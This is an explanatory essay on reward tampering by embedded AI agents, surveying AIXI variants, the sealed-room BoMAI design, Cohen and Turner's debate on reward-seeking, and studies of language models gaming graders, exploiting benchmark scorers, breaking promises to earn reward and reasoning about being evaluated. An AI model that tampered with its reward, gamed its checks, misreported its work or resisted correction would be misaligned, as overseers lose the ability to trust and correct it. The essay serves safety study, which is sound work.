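Joint AIXI is hard to analyse because none of its hypotheses describes the process that produces its actions. Reflective AIXI avoids this difficulty by using a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, suggest that such an oracle would make it possible to model a predictor embedded in the environment it predicts. Because the agent and its hypotheses use the same oracle, those hypotheses can include a world that contains the agent.

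In the version of reflective AIXI in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016), the reward is still part of the percepts that the environment returns, as in AIXI. Actions are "only *contextual*", which means that an environment takes them as inputs and does not assign them probabilities. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent approach, partly because an algorithm can approximate it more closely the longer it runs. They see its main weakness as its assumption of unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how it would treat opportunities to improve itself.

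Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It plans only one step ahead, choosing the action with the highest estimated long-term value. It assumes its policy and environment are independent, so it would not treat its choice to pull a lever as evidence about whether the environment gives high rewards. It learns about itself from its behaviour, but its reward still comes from the environment as part of the percept.

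*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops the independence assumption. Its agents have hypotheses about whole universes, each of which includes the agent, how it learns, and everything around it. Universes with similar agents are simpler to describe, so the agents start out expecting others to resemble them.

The main application is to cooperation. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two identical agents must each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent will cooperate if it treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's choice. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to ensure that the agent's hypotheses include the actual universe, so that the agent's predictions converge.

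Such a universe can contain a reward button, as AIXI's environment programs can. The framework adds the agent's policy to the world, and its agents base their decisions on predictions of their percepts and actions. A more accurate self-model might help such an agent avoid the anvil, but would not alone stop it from pressing the button.

Wyeth and Hutter leave aside more radical departures from AIXI, such as infra-Bayesian physicalism. Vanessa Kosoy proposed it in 2021 as a formal theory of naturalized induction, Bensinger's term for learning by an agent that can form hypotheses about its own physical make-up. Of the models Wyeth and Hutter compare, Orseau and Ring's places the agent most fully in the world, and it replaces the reward signal with a utility function over histories.

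## Can an embedded agent be denied every opportunity to tamper?

AIXI seizes its reward button because its actions can reach the button. Kumar and colleagues doubt that designers can solve this problem in general by putting the button out of reach, for example in a locked room. Writing about the digital assistant that learns from its user's ratings, they state that "any feedback mechanism will be influenceable". They define the tampering problem as designing agents that pursue an objective even though they can influence every mechanism for describing it.

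### The argument in four premises

Their reason is that the agent and its feedback mechanism share one causally connected world. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Feedback reaches the learner through a physical process.
2. That process belongs to the same causally connected world as the effects of the agent's actions.
3. Some possible state of this world therefore makes the observed feedback differ from the true feedback.
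4. A sufficiently capable agent can bring about such a state.

If all four premises hold, no design can deny a sufficiently capable agent every opportunity to tamper.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, because some device has to compute the reward and deliver it to the learner.

Premise 2 is true but weaker than it looks. Even in a connected world, some actions cannot affect some pieces of feedback, because effects take time. For example, an assistant cannot change a rating that its learning algorithm used yesterday.

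Premise 3 depends only on premise 1. Every physical device has states in which it fails. Dust can jam a meter, and a stray particle can flip a bit in memory. But the existence of such a state does not mean that any of the agent's actions makes it more likely.

The argument therefore depends on premise 4, and whether that premise is true depends on what "capable" means. If it means "able to reach the reward mechanism", the premise is true by definition and the conclusion is uninformative. If it means "good at planning", the premise may be false, because a planner can only choose among the action sequences available to it. An agent with three actions and ten steps has 59,049 possible sequences. If none of them affects the meter, a better planner will discover this sooner but still be unable to tamper with it.

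It helps to treat opportunity as a matter of degree. Let $P^{\pi}(C)$ be the probability that the feedback becomes corrupt when the agent follows policy $\pi$, and let $\pi_0$ be the policy of doing nothing. The agent's opportunity is then

$$\max_{\pi} P^{\pi}(C) - P^{\pi_0}(C).$$

If a meter fails by itself in 1 run out of 1,000, and the agent's best attempt at tampering raises this to 3 in 1,000, the opportunity to tamper is the difference, 0.002. The environment and the available actions set this maximum, and the agent's planning ability determines how close it gets. In a causally connected world the opportunity may never be zero, but a designer could accept one in a billion.

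Premise 4 is more plausible than this suggests, for two reasons. First, people give more capable agents more tasks, tools and human contact, all of which widen the agents' choice of actions. Second, designers don't know the limit of what those actions can achieve. A programmer working on *Super Mario* would probably have put the chance of a player rewriting the game's code at zero.

### A strong claim and a concession

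Kumar and colleagues concede that careful design may satisfy the secure feedback assumption in some cases, and they count ordinary simulators as already secure. This is compatible with their stronger claim if we read that claim as a forecast. The claim comes from an example in which a person gives the feedback, and they expect feedback that agents can influence to become the norm for important applications, particularly those that need human feedback. Uesato and colleagues write more cautiously that it "may not be possible" to keep sufficiently general agents away from their reward functions.

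Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) go further in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, arguing that no designer can close every loophole in the procedure for rewarding an advanced agent, because an agent with enough power over the world could intervene anywhere in it. They assume premise 4, since the agent would first need a route to that power. Their own proposal is meant to make such a route useless.

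A simulator judged secure can also be vulnerable, because a bug like the one in *Super Mario* can let an agent's actions inside the simulation reach the program that calculates the reward.

### Large actions and shared parts

Kumar and colleagues list several factors that make tampering easier or harder. One is how much a single action does, because an agent that explores may tamper by accident. Suppose a robot chooses at random among eight joint movements, and knocking over its meter takes ten particular movements in a row. The chance on a given attempt is 1 in $8^{10}$, or about one in a billion. If the robot instead chooses among 100 instructions for a lower-level controller, one of which is to clear the table where the meter stands, the chance is 1 in 100.

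Whether an agent can be kept from tampering also depends on how closely its task is tied to the feedback mechanism. If policies that do the task well have little in common with policies that tamper, the agent may learn the task without ever coming near its reward mechanism. But if the mechanism is made of things the agent has to handle to do its job, accidental tampering becomes hard to avoid.

For the digital assistant, doing the task and being able to tamper are almost inseparable, because the user it serves also scores it. To be useful, it has to predict how the user will react to what it shows them, and it can use the same predictions to raise its ratings. Its ordinary work also gives it ways to influence the user. Kumar and colleagues point out that it will naturally recommend political articles, some of which will be polarising.

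A robot that moves boxes can work in a different room from its supervisor, but an assistant that never communicated with its user would be useless. The designer could ask someone else to score transcripts of the conversations. That person would still read anything the assistant had written to persuade its reader, and would know less about what the user wanted.

Kumar and colleagues cite mixed evidence on how far software can shift people's judgements. One study found that recommendation algorithms significantly influenced how much people said they enjoyed films and jokes, but most large experiments on political polarisation found fairly mild effects, in both directions.

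Their example of an AI trading firm shows a looser coupling. To increase net profit, the AI does the firm's research, writes and runs programs, and trades. Many of the firm's assets are rarely traded, so a program estimates their value. The AI finds subtle changes to this program that overstate the profit. The system is so complicated that nobody can easily tell whether it works, so the AI does not need to persuade anyone.

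Unlike the assistant's user, the firm can check independently by selling everything and counting the cash. If its books show $1 million and the sale brings in $10, the program was wrong. But if selling and rebuying everything costs 2% of the firm's value, a monthly check would cost it about 21.5% a year. A yearly check would cost 2%, but tampering could go unnoticed for up to twelve months.

The firm could also keep the valuation program on a computer that the AI cannot write to. This would stop the AI from editing the program, but not from gaming it by buying assets that the program overvalues. No comparable barrier exists for the assistant, because the mechanism it must not tamper with is its user's mind.

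### Isolation as computer security

Putting the valuation program on another machine is an ordinary security measure, and recent work on language-model agents gives some idea of how well such measures work. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave models multi-step tasks involving files and software tools. Simple changes to the environment, such as removing the grader's own files from the agent's workspace, cut the share of runs with an exploit by 5.7 percentage points, from about 6.5% to 0.8% (a relative reduction of 87.7%). The models completed as many tasks as before. The exploits included reading leaked answers and skipping required steps as well as tampering.

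Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, examined 178 benchmark task packages in which agents had exploited the scoring, and asked whether a given protection would have made each exploit impossible. They sorted the weaknesses into seven types. Running the scorer in a separate environment would have removed the weakness in 82% to 95% of the affected packages for four types: hidden information that the agent could read, trusted files that it could alter, undeclared routes into the scoring process, and rewards from an untrusted source. Making the task files read-only would have removed about a third of the cases involving trusted files.

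These figures come from tracing recorded exploits rather than rerunning the agents, so they leave out any new route a blocked agent might have found. Some problems also remained under every protection, because no form of isolation helps if the scorer awards a pass when its own check breaks down, or if the success criterion is too weak. Exploiting a weak criterion is gaming, which isolation cannot prevent.

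An isolated scorer also has to open whatever the agent submits. In one theorem-proving task, Zheng and colleagues found a submission that disabled part of the check, even though the scorer ran in a separate environment and worked as designed. Isolation can limit this opportunity to tamper but cannot eliminate it, because the scorer needs a submission to score. The assistant and its user are an extreme case of the same problem.

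*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) offers some evidence that a weaker defender can make tampering harder for a stronger agent, although Premise 4 might suggest that protection fails as soon as the agent is more capable than its designer. The paper's method copies only the agent's expected outputs into a fresh environment for scoring, then uses weaker models to strengthen the scorer further. This reduced the success rate of attacks by stronger agents that had played no part in the process, though not to zero, and largely preserved their ability to complete the tasks honestly.

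### Learning from old data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from data collected before it acted, so it cannot have influenced that data. Kumar and colleagues say that opportunities to tamper may then be absent or severely limited.

They expect, however, that realistic deployments will alternate between collecting data, learning and acting. Suppose a company trains an assistant on 10,000 rated conversations between customers and human staff, releases it, and retrains it every month on its own conversations. The assistant cannot have affected the first set of ratings. The second set comes from people who have spent a month talking to it, and if it has encouraged some of them to depend on addictive games, their ratings will reflect this. Retraining less often would delay the problem, but also the correction of ordinary mistakes.

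A learner can't influence purely offline data, but other influences may have corrupted it. If the original conversations came from an older assistant that had learned to manipulate its users, the ratings would already be corrupt, and the new assistant might learn to manipulate users too.

Protection during training also does not remove opportunities to tamper that arise later. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares the agent to a bear that performs tricks for fish. Once the bear is an adult and realises that it can take the fish from its trainer's hands, it has little reason to perform. Similarly, an AI that had no chance to tamper in training might later reinterpret its past rewards as coming from a particular mechanism, and seize that mechanism when it could. Whether training produces agents that pursue reward in this way is a separate question, but training on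 an offline dataset cannot rule it out.

### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a complete agent design based on isolation. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is a variant of AIXI that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. It acts in episodes with a fixed number of steps and tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode before the door opens by assigning a reward of 0 to every remaining step.

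BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave the room until the rewards for the episode are final. In the causal diagram, no path runs from an action through the outside world to a reward that the agent is trying to maximise. Tampering or seizing power outside the room would therefore gain it nothing. BoMAI still has an opportunity to tamper inside the room, because the operator who gives the rewards is there with it.

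#### What the room must guarantee

No information may leave while the door is closed. Cohen and colleagues propose putting the operator in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and a second concrete box. A Faraday cage around the outer concrete box blocks electromagnetic signals. The computer sits in the wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen but cannot touch the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams that shine through the glass. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's role much less dangerous than working as a coal miner or an astronaut.

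The design relies on assumptions about physics, including a complete list of the ways information can travel and the operator's inability to start a nuclear reaction with only a body and clothes. The paper dismisses the idea that an operator could send signals by walking around and blocking neutrinos, because a person stops only about one neutrino every few years. It puts the cost of the box well within the budget of a nation or a large company.

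#### What the agent must believe

Even in a perfect room, BoMAI might try to tamper with its reward, because it acts on what it has learned about the world. It might give weight to the hypothesis that its reward is the number the computer stores rather than the number the operator enters. It could then try to trick the operator into starting, after leaving the room, a process that alters the stored number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit everything BoMAI has observed. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram does not guarantee safe behaviour.

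Their remedy is to make BoMAI favour hypotheses that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A hypothesis that uses $\ell$ memory cells is weighted in proportion to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. The idea is that a hypothesis about stored rewards has to track the outside world as well as the room. If this takes 20 extra cells and $\beta$ is one half, the hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of an otherwise similar one that tracks only the room.

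"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" proves that as $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless hypotheses approaches 1. The theorem gives no time by which this will happen, and for any particular $\beta$ it might never happen. A smaller $\beta$ also lowers the initial weight of the true hypothesis, which weakens the paper's limit on how often BoMAI must ask a human mentor what to do.

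The proof also assumes that every sufficiently accurate but harmful hypothesis needs more memory than the truth. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues compared ten simulated control tasks and found that successful agents tended to use larger neural networks when the task had more variables. The smallest task had 2 variables and a network 20 units wide, and the two largest had 24 variables and networks 400 and 1,600 units wide. But these were different tasks, and the relevant comparison is between one environment and a larger one that contains it. Finally, the proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer running BoMAI, so the room and the software have to secure this part of the reward channel.

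#### The person in the room

BoMAI has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues accept this because they think deception inside the room is not dangerous and people can correct it by trial and error. They worry more about blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. That works if the operator ignores all of BoMAI's output. But an operator who wants to use a proposed cancer treatment has to act on some of it, and may not know which parts are safe.

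The 2021 paper describes two variants that aim for correct answers. In one, two agents argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. The other replaces the operator's approval with a test of prediction. After talking to the agent, the operator states how likely some event is, and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happens. If the event happens, an operator who said 90% would score −0.11, and one who said 10% would score −2.30. Misleading the operator therefore lowers the expected score. Cohen and colleagues note that this version still needs the box, because without it the agent would have reason to gain power and replace the operator with a better predictor.

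#### What isolation costs

BoMAI is far from practical, since it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. A more modest agent could run in the room, but the room would limit its actions: the trading firm's AI could not place orders from inside, and the digital assistant could not send an email. An agent that values only the current episode also has no reason to start a project whose reward would come in a later one. The design gains its security by giving up most of the actions and long-term goals that make general agents useful.

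### From principle to practice

The premises about physics show at most that the opportunity to tamper is greater than zero. Whether this is a practical problem depends partly on the number of attempts. If each training episode has an independent one-in-a-million chance of stumbling on a way to tamper, the chance that at least one of a million episodes does so is about 63%. A designer who trains on that scale cannot ignore a route because it is obscure. But repetition makes tampering more likely only if some available action leads to the reward mechanism, and good isolation can remove such actions or make their success far less likely than one in a million.

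The inference from "unavoidable in principle" to "unavoidable in practice" is therefore stronger for some tasks than for others. It is weak for a program that plays a board game in a well-tested simulator, or for a robot that sorts parts while a computer in another building does the scoring. It is much stronger for an assistant that talks all day to the person who rates it, because the assistant cannot do its job without having an opportunity to tamper. In intermediate cases such as the trading firm, designers can make the system more secure by spending more money or by accepting a slower or less useful system, and they may stop before the opportunity is negligible.

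Uesato and colleagues point out that tampering requires both the ability and an incentive. They assume that an agent can influence its feedback, and look for learning methods that give it no incentive to do so.

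## Does the chance to tamper give an agent a reason to?

An agent with an opportunity to tamper has an incentive to do so only if its objective ranks tampering above the alternatives. An agent with both the opportunity and the incentive may still not tamper, like the agents in the blue-tile grids that planned too few steps ahead to find the tile. An agent can also tamper without any incentive, as when a robot knocks over its meter while trying out random movements.

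Causal influence diagrams show the incentives of an agent that is assumed to maximise a stated objective. Everitt and colleagues note that these incentives matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them. There is more room for disagreement about real systems, because a program that learned from reward need not have reward as its objective.

### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper even if its designers had specified the task perfectly. Cohen explains the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and The Conversation published a shorter version, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*.

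The argument rules out gaming by assuming a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 and correctly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent isn't given a model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect this number.

Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The distal hypothesis is that its reward is the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that its reward is the number the camera records. (The names refer to how far each cause is from the agent's own computation.) The best plan is to improve the world if the distal hypothesis is right, but to control what the camera records if the proximal hypothesis is right.

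The agent can test the distal and proximal hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a number on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and the paper shows 0.9, the distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal one predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9, so it drops the distal hypothesis. This inference is correct, because the designers wired the computer to take the reward from the camera.

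The argument needs six assumptions:

| Assumption | Step that needs it |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person could | It thinks of both hypotheses |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes account of the value of information | It is willing to pay for a test |
| 3. It has no strong initial bias towards the distal hypothesis | It takes the proximal hypothesis seriously |
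| 4. Testing costs little | It runs the test |
| 5. Its range of actions is rich enough to make lasting control of the reward possible | It has a plan worth carrying out |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker opponent at any game it is possible to win | People cannot stop it |

Under the first four assumptions, the agent arrives at the proximal hypothesis. Whether tampering would then gain it more reward depends on the last two, because people would probably switch off an agent they found covering its camera. Cohen therefore expects an agent that cannot overcome such opposition to leave its reward alone. If he is right, a weaker agent's good behaviour is poor evidence that it has no incentive to tamper.

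### When is the test worth running?

Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, control of the camera would earn 1, and a test costs one step's reward. The agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of $p$ and will have $n$ steps left after the test. If we ignore the risk that someone switches it off, the test is worthwhile when

$$0.4\,p\,n > 0.6, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n > \frac{1.5}{p}.$$

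It needs more than 15 remaining steps when $p = 0.1$, and more than 1.5 billion when $p$ is one in a billion. A strong enough bias towards the distal hypothesis or a short enough horizon can therefore block the argument.

Cohen thinks a chess program has such a bias. "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler hypothesis than "I am on a planet called Earth, where a computer is simulating a chess game and rewards me when it records a win". The program would also struggle to test the second hypothesis by making chess moves. He expects the bias to disappear in agents that do more general work, because an agent that has to understand cameras and computers to do its job can represent the proximal hypothesis with little added complexity.

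One of the interviewers suggested teaching the agent that the paper does not count. The trainers could cover the camera a few times and tell the agent to disregard those rewards. But they would need a way to tell it, such as a button, and the agent could then adopt the hypothesis that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody presses the button. This hypothesis is slightly more complex than the original, so many such exceptions might eventually create a strong bias against it. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether this can work.

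An agent with a short horizon, such as one that cares only about the next hour's rewards, has little reason to run a long experiment, but if it can stop the clock within an hour and a half, the hour may never end. Cohen has also worked on a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst outcome that any plausible hypothesis predicts. For an untried plan, such as covering the camera, some hypothesis will usually predict a low reward, so the agent avoids it.

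The paper's most alarming conclusion is that the agent would compete with people for all available energy. Once the agent controls the camera, it can still reduce the risk that an asteroid or a person will damage it. Raising its chance of permanent maximum reward from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$ gains it almost nothing, but an agent that maximises expected reward will accept any improvement that doesn't require giving up reward. This step requires a very long horizon as well as assumptions 5 and 6, whereas the incentive to test the camera requires much less.

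### Reward as a cause of behaviour

The six assumptions describe an agent that chooses actions to get reward. The hosts of Hear This Idea put to Cohen an objection from Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2022 that reward is not, in general, what trained agents optimise. Turner's main target is the family of algorithms called policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly. In the simplest version, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters $w$ after each episode by

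$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\, G_t \,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(A_t \mid S_t).$$

Here $\pi_w(A_t \mid S_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, $G_t$ is the return that followed, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The gradient $\nabla_w$ gives the direction of change that makes the action more likely. The return is a multiplier in the update, so a higher return makes the change larger. The policy takes a state and outputs an action, and the formula doesn't require it to represent reward or to prefer actions because they bring reward.

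Turner's example is an AI that puts away trash while a person presses a reward button. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the trash reaching the can, such as those for recognising and grasping trash. Later the AI works out that the button causes these changes and considers pressing it. Its training has not strengthened any preference for pressing the button. It can also predict that pressing the button would turn it into an agent that presses buttons and leaves the trash on the floor, which makes pressing it a bad plan by the AI's current values.

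One reply is that training selects for policies with high reward, so it should eventually produce policies that seek reward. Turner answers that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the AI earns reward exactly when trash reaches the can, training that selects for reward also selects for putting trash in the can. Natural selection selected for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives), but most people do not make that their goal.

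Theorems that guarantee convergence to the reward-maximising policy do not show that a real agent will learn to tamper, either. They typically require the agent to keep trying every action, which would soon destroy a robot in the real world. Suppose an agent can tamper by pressing a button, its policy gives that action a probability of one in a million, and training involves 10,000 choices. There is a 99% chance that the agent never presses the button, so that no update directly reinforces pressing it. If the agent presses it by accident, the update makes another press more likely. Turner therefore recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

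### Cohen's replies

Cohen replies that a sufficiently capable agent must work out new goals as it acts. He imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, each 50 times. To do well, it must treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence of what it should be doing. A physical process produces that observation, so the agent may be able to interfere with the process. This is true whether or not we call the observation "reward".

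This reply is persuasive for agents that learn their goals as they work, but it doesn't show that they will pursue the number used in the training algorithm. An assistant might instead seek to hear its user say "perfect". It would then have an incentive to influence the user or the microphone, which is still a tampering problem.

Cohen also doubts that an agent could maximise reward far better than any person without trying to. He describes the chess program as a reward maximiser that is certain its reward comes only from winning, while others would say it simply wants to win. He thinks the two descriptions are equivalent, but prefers his own because it makes clear how strong a bias the agent needs in order to be safe.

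He considers natural selection a slow and inefficient optimiser that acts only on lives people have actually lived. Sperm banks have not existed long enough for it to adapt people to them. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could train a policy on imagined cases, including cases in which reward and the things that usually accompany it do not occur together. This answers the analogy only for algorithms that train this way, and only if the imagined cases include opportunities to tamper.

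The two positions overlap more than they seem to. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, and Cohen accepts that a chess program would not. They disagree about agents between these two, especially general agents that acquire their goals through training.

Language models have weakened one part of Turner's case. He had reasoned that a policy would learn to care about trash before it had a concept of reward, so early updates could not strengthen thoughts about reward. But a language model learns about rewards and graders from text before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a model that both reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward, and interferes with the reward signal to get it.

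### Do trained models seek reward?

Behaviour alone usually can't show whether the chance to tamper gives an agent a reason to do so. A model that aims to please its grader (the program or model that scores its output) acts like one that aims to do the task whenever the grader rewards the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes about its grader.

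Researchers train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One set implies that the grader rewards one style of code and the model's developer prefers another. The other set reverses the preferences. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the difference in their behaviour measures how far the model follows the grader. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve them or recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that.

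Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, which had received no safety training. They used style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, so that the model would have little reason of its own to prefer either option. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints tended to side more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation. When the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, the average difference changed little. The model had therefore become more sensitive to graders in particular rather than to authorities in general.

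A further experiment gave the model a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewards completion changed little. The opposite belief had a large effect and made the model honest. The model's honesty appears to have depended on what it thought would earn reward.

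Training a model to exploit its tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results count against the view that reinforcement learning leaves reward out of a model's motives, but they do not show that the models want to tamper. A model that breaks a promise in order to complete a task still earns reward by completing it. One transcript comes closer to Turner's test: a user asked for an odd number, the prompt revealed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. But Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript as an illustration, and even in that case the model did not tamper with the grader. Their definition also covers both models that value approval for itself and models that seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

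Asking the models about their reasons may not help. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. OpenAI found that in some scenarios near the end of a reinforcement learning run, the reasoning was so elaborate that researchers could not easily tell whether the model thought it was in training. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model whose reasoning contained so many layers of guesses about its testers that a reader could interpret it in almost any way.

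Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suppressed a model's internal representations of being graded, according to a company report that a reader quotes in the online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The model then earned less reward in the training environments, so the representations did influence its behaviour. But most of the changes were in style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour.

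### Scoring the future by today's standard

Designers can also try to remove the incentive by giving the agent a different objective. A standard agent at time $k$ in the model with a modifiable reward function tries to maximise

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t),$$

where $\Theta_t$ stands for the settings of the reward function at each future step. The agent can raise this sum by changing the settings. Everitt and colleagues examine an alternative they call current-reward-function optimisation, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite themselves. The agent scores the whole future with the settings in force when it chooses:

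$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

The only difference is the subscript on $\Theta$. Later settings no longer enter the score, so the agent has no direct reason to alter them. More generous present settings would raise the score, but the agent's action can't change them because they were in place before it chose that action.

In the jammed meter example, an agent that predicts how many steps it will work, and scores each at 1 by its present rule, gives steady work a score of 10. It gives jamming the meter and then working a score of 9, even though the meter would have shown a total of 45. Both agents have the same opportunity to tamper, and both may know that they are part of the world, so they differ only in their objectives.

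An agent can still have an indirect reason to interfere. If it takes into account that its reward function may change and that its future self will then follow the new one, it has a reason to protect the present function so that its later actions serve its present goal. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, where the initial settings wrongly reward rocks, such an agent avoids both the tiles and the user who would correct it, and then collects rocks. Avoiding the user already counts as tampering under the designer's conditions.

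Everitt and colleagues' other version ignores this effect. It plans as if it would control all its future actions and pursue its present goal throughout, so it has no reason to protect or change its reward function. In the grid, it neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles, so the user corrects its settings and it collects diamonds. But it also won't protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing between the two versions based on whether protection from accidents or openness to correction matters more.

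The result for this second version requires that rewards depend only on the state and that the reward function be private, meaning that its settings do not directly affect the rest of the world. If other agents can read the settings, for example, an agent might change them to convince the others that it will cooperate. For the first version, the settings must also carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might change them to see how the user reacts.

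A designer can write this objective directly into a program that predicts outcomes and compares plans. But training a neural network with rewards does not guarantee that the network will adopt the objective, so the dispute between Turner and Cohen applies here too.

### Stable pointers to value

Demski and Garrabrant discuss a similar design, the observation-utility maximiser. An ordinary reward maximiser treats the box that computes its reward as an object in the world and looks for ways to make it produce large numbers. An observation-utility maximiser instead uses the box's current function to score the observations it expects from each plan, so it loses that reason to hack the box.

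The agent may still have a reason to falsify its observations, like the surveillance agent that short-circuited its cameras. Even if designers prevent this, they have to specify a utility function that gives the right score to every future the agent might consider. Nobody knows how to write such a function for most goals people care about.

An alternative is to tell the agent to pursue whatever certain people value. The utility function then contains a pointer to their values, which lie outside the agent, instead of a complete description of them. The agent must identify the right people in its model of the world and work out what they value. It must also not count changing their values as a way of satisfying them, which is the mistake the digital assistant would make if it got its user hooked on games.

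A stable pointer to value would keep referring to what the designers meant as the agent learned more and gained more power over the people the pointer refers to. Demski and Garrabrant treat finding such a pointer as part of robust delegation, in which a less capable agent has to hand its goals to a more capable one. The more capable agent must respect those goals even though it could easily manipulate the other agent, and the two may describe the world in quite different terms.

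Three possible pointers for the assistant each have a drawback. "The user's latest ratings" is easy to follow but gives the assistant a reason to manipulate the user. "The user's preferences on the first day" removes that reason but makes early mistakes permanent. "The preferences the user would have now if the assistant had not influenced them" allows for ordinary changes of mind, but no one can observe those preferences.

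Everitt and colleagues study a version of the third. Their counterfactual agent predicts how the user would have set its reward function if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, and then maximises that function. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent following the safe policy would go to the user and stay there. The counterfactual agent predicts that the user would then have chosen diamonds, so it collects diamonds however the tiles are set. Flipping a tile cannot change what would have happened under the safe policy. But the agent needs an accurate causal model of how the user updates the settings, and it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

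Everitt and colleagues also analyse Bayesian reward learning. Under conditions like those above, an agent that learns this way has no reason to influence the user's feedback except to make it more informative. It therefore has no reason to deliberately change the user's answer, but it might still interrogate the user by force to get the answer sooner.

### What a goal can be about

These designs differ in what the agent's goal refers to. The Cartesian world models framework compares the options by assuming a boundary between agent and environment. Environmental states produce observations, observations change the agent's internal state, the internal state determines an action, and the action changes the environment. A utility function can score environmental states, observations, internal states or actions, and each choice makes different failures attractive to the agent.

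| What the goal concerns | Example | Failure it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| States of the world | As many paperclips as possible | Taking resources that people need, though deceiving itself gains nothing |
| Observations | Camera images of a clean floor | Creating a false scene for the camera |
| Internal states | A belief that the floor is clean | Editing its memory, or creating a false scene that changes its belief |
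| Its own actions | Performing actions that a supervisor approves of | Preventing a shutdown so that it can keep acting |

Only the two middle rows involve the agent deceiving itself. A goal about the world removes the incentive to do so, but a badly chosen goal is still dangerous. A goal about actions is harmless if the agent values only its next movement and not the consequences. If the agent also values approval for its later actions, it has a reason to stay in operation and to influence the supervisor.

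One proposed remedy is for the agent to choose a whole decision rule by how highly the supervisor would rate it, instead of choosing each action by the approval it will bring. A rule that openly manipulates the supervisor would then receive a low rating, though an unsafe rule that looks safe could still receive a high one. Decoupled approval, the training method from Uesato and colleagues, draws on a related idea.

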